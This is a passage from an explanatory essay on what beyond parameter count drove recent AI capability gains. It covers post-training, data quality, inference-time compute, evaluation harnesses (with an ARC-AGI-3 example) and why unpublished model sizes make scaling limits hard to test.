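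Much of the rest most likely came from training after pretraining. The best evidence comes from open models, whose sizes are known. The 13-billion-parameter models that Zhang and colleagues studied improved enormously in mathematics, and post-training seems to have driven much of the gain. The number of parameters had not changed, whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or mostly brings out existing ones (the dispute covered earlier). *On the Slow Death of Scaling* also credits techniques that add little training compute, such as instruction fine-tuning, training small models on the output of larger ones, and retrieving documents.

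Better data helped as well. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2024 that careful cleaning and filtering could produce equally powerful models from much smaller datasets. The AI Index reports several such cases in biology, including a genomics model with 200 million parameters that outperformed one nearly 200 times larger. Those two models also differed in design, so data quality may not have made the difference.

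Another source of gains is computation at the time of answering. The AI100 panel describes the frontier as shifting towards reasoning and inference-time compute, which Marcus calls test-time compute. This is still scaling, since it uses more processor time for each answer, but it does not change the model's parameters. It also depends on training, because a model has to learn to use the extra time well. Separating the two contributions would require testing the same models with different amounts of time, before and after that training.

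The software around a model, called a harness, can matter just as much. It presents tasks to the model, carries out the model's actions and manages its access to earlier steps. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. It scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed.

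The model's parameters were the same in both tests, so more than a third of the available score depended on the harness. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the model could not represent the harder puzzles. But the harness does not explain the whole rise since the spring, because the Standard result, which the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons, is more than 100 times the best score at launch.

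### Parameter counts that developers do not publish

The ceiling argument is about models that grow while their first representation stays the same. Testing it at the frontier would require a series of models that share a tokenizer, data, post-training and harness, and differ only in parameter count. Developers of closed models have mostly not published parameter counts, so outsiders cannot even plot capability against size, let alone hold the other factors fixed.

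Prices give a rough indication of model size. Narayanan and Kapoor observed in 2024 that GPT-4o cost a quarter as much to use as GPT-4 and performed similarly or better, and that the most expensive model from each of three leading developers was no longer its most capable. They inferred that developers were making models smaller and training them for longer. This is plausible, but prices also depend on hardware, efficiency and competition, and prices from 2024 don't show how large the models of 2026 are.

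The failure of past stall forecasts is also only limited evidence that future ones will fail. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of processor clock speeds, which rose for decades until manufacturers decided in the 2000s that further increases were too costly and mostly pointless. Nothing in the earlier trend indicated that it would end. Scaling could likewise end through a business decision, even if no model has reached the limit of what it can represent.

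The record refutes the suggestion that deep learning was close to its limits in 2022 and contradicts the view that GPT-5 was only marginally better than GPT-4. However, these gains do not show whether larger models alone would have produced them, or whether adding parameters alone would eventually stop helping, because frontier developers also changed their data, training methods and software.
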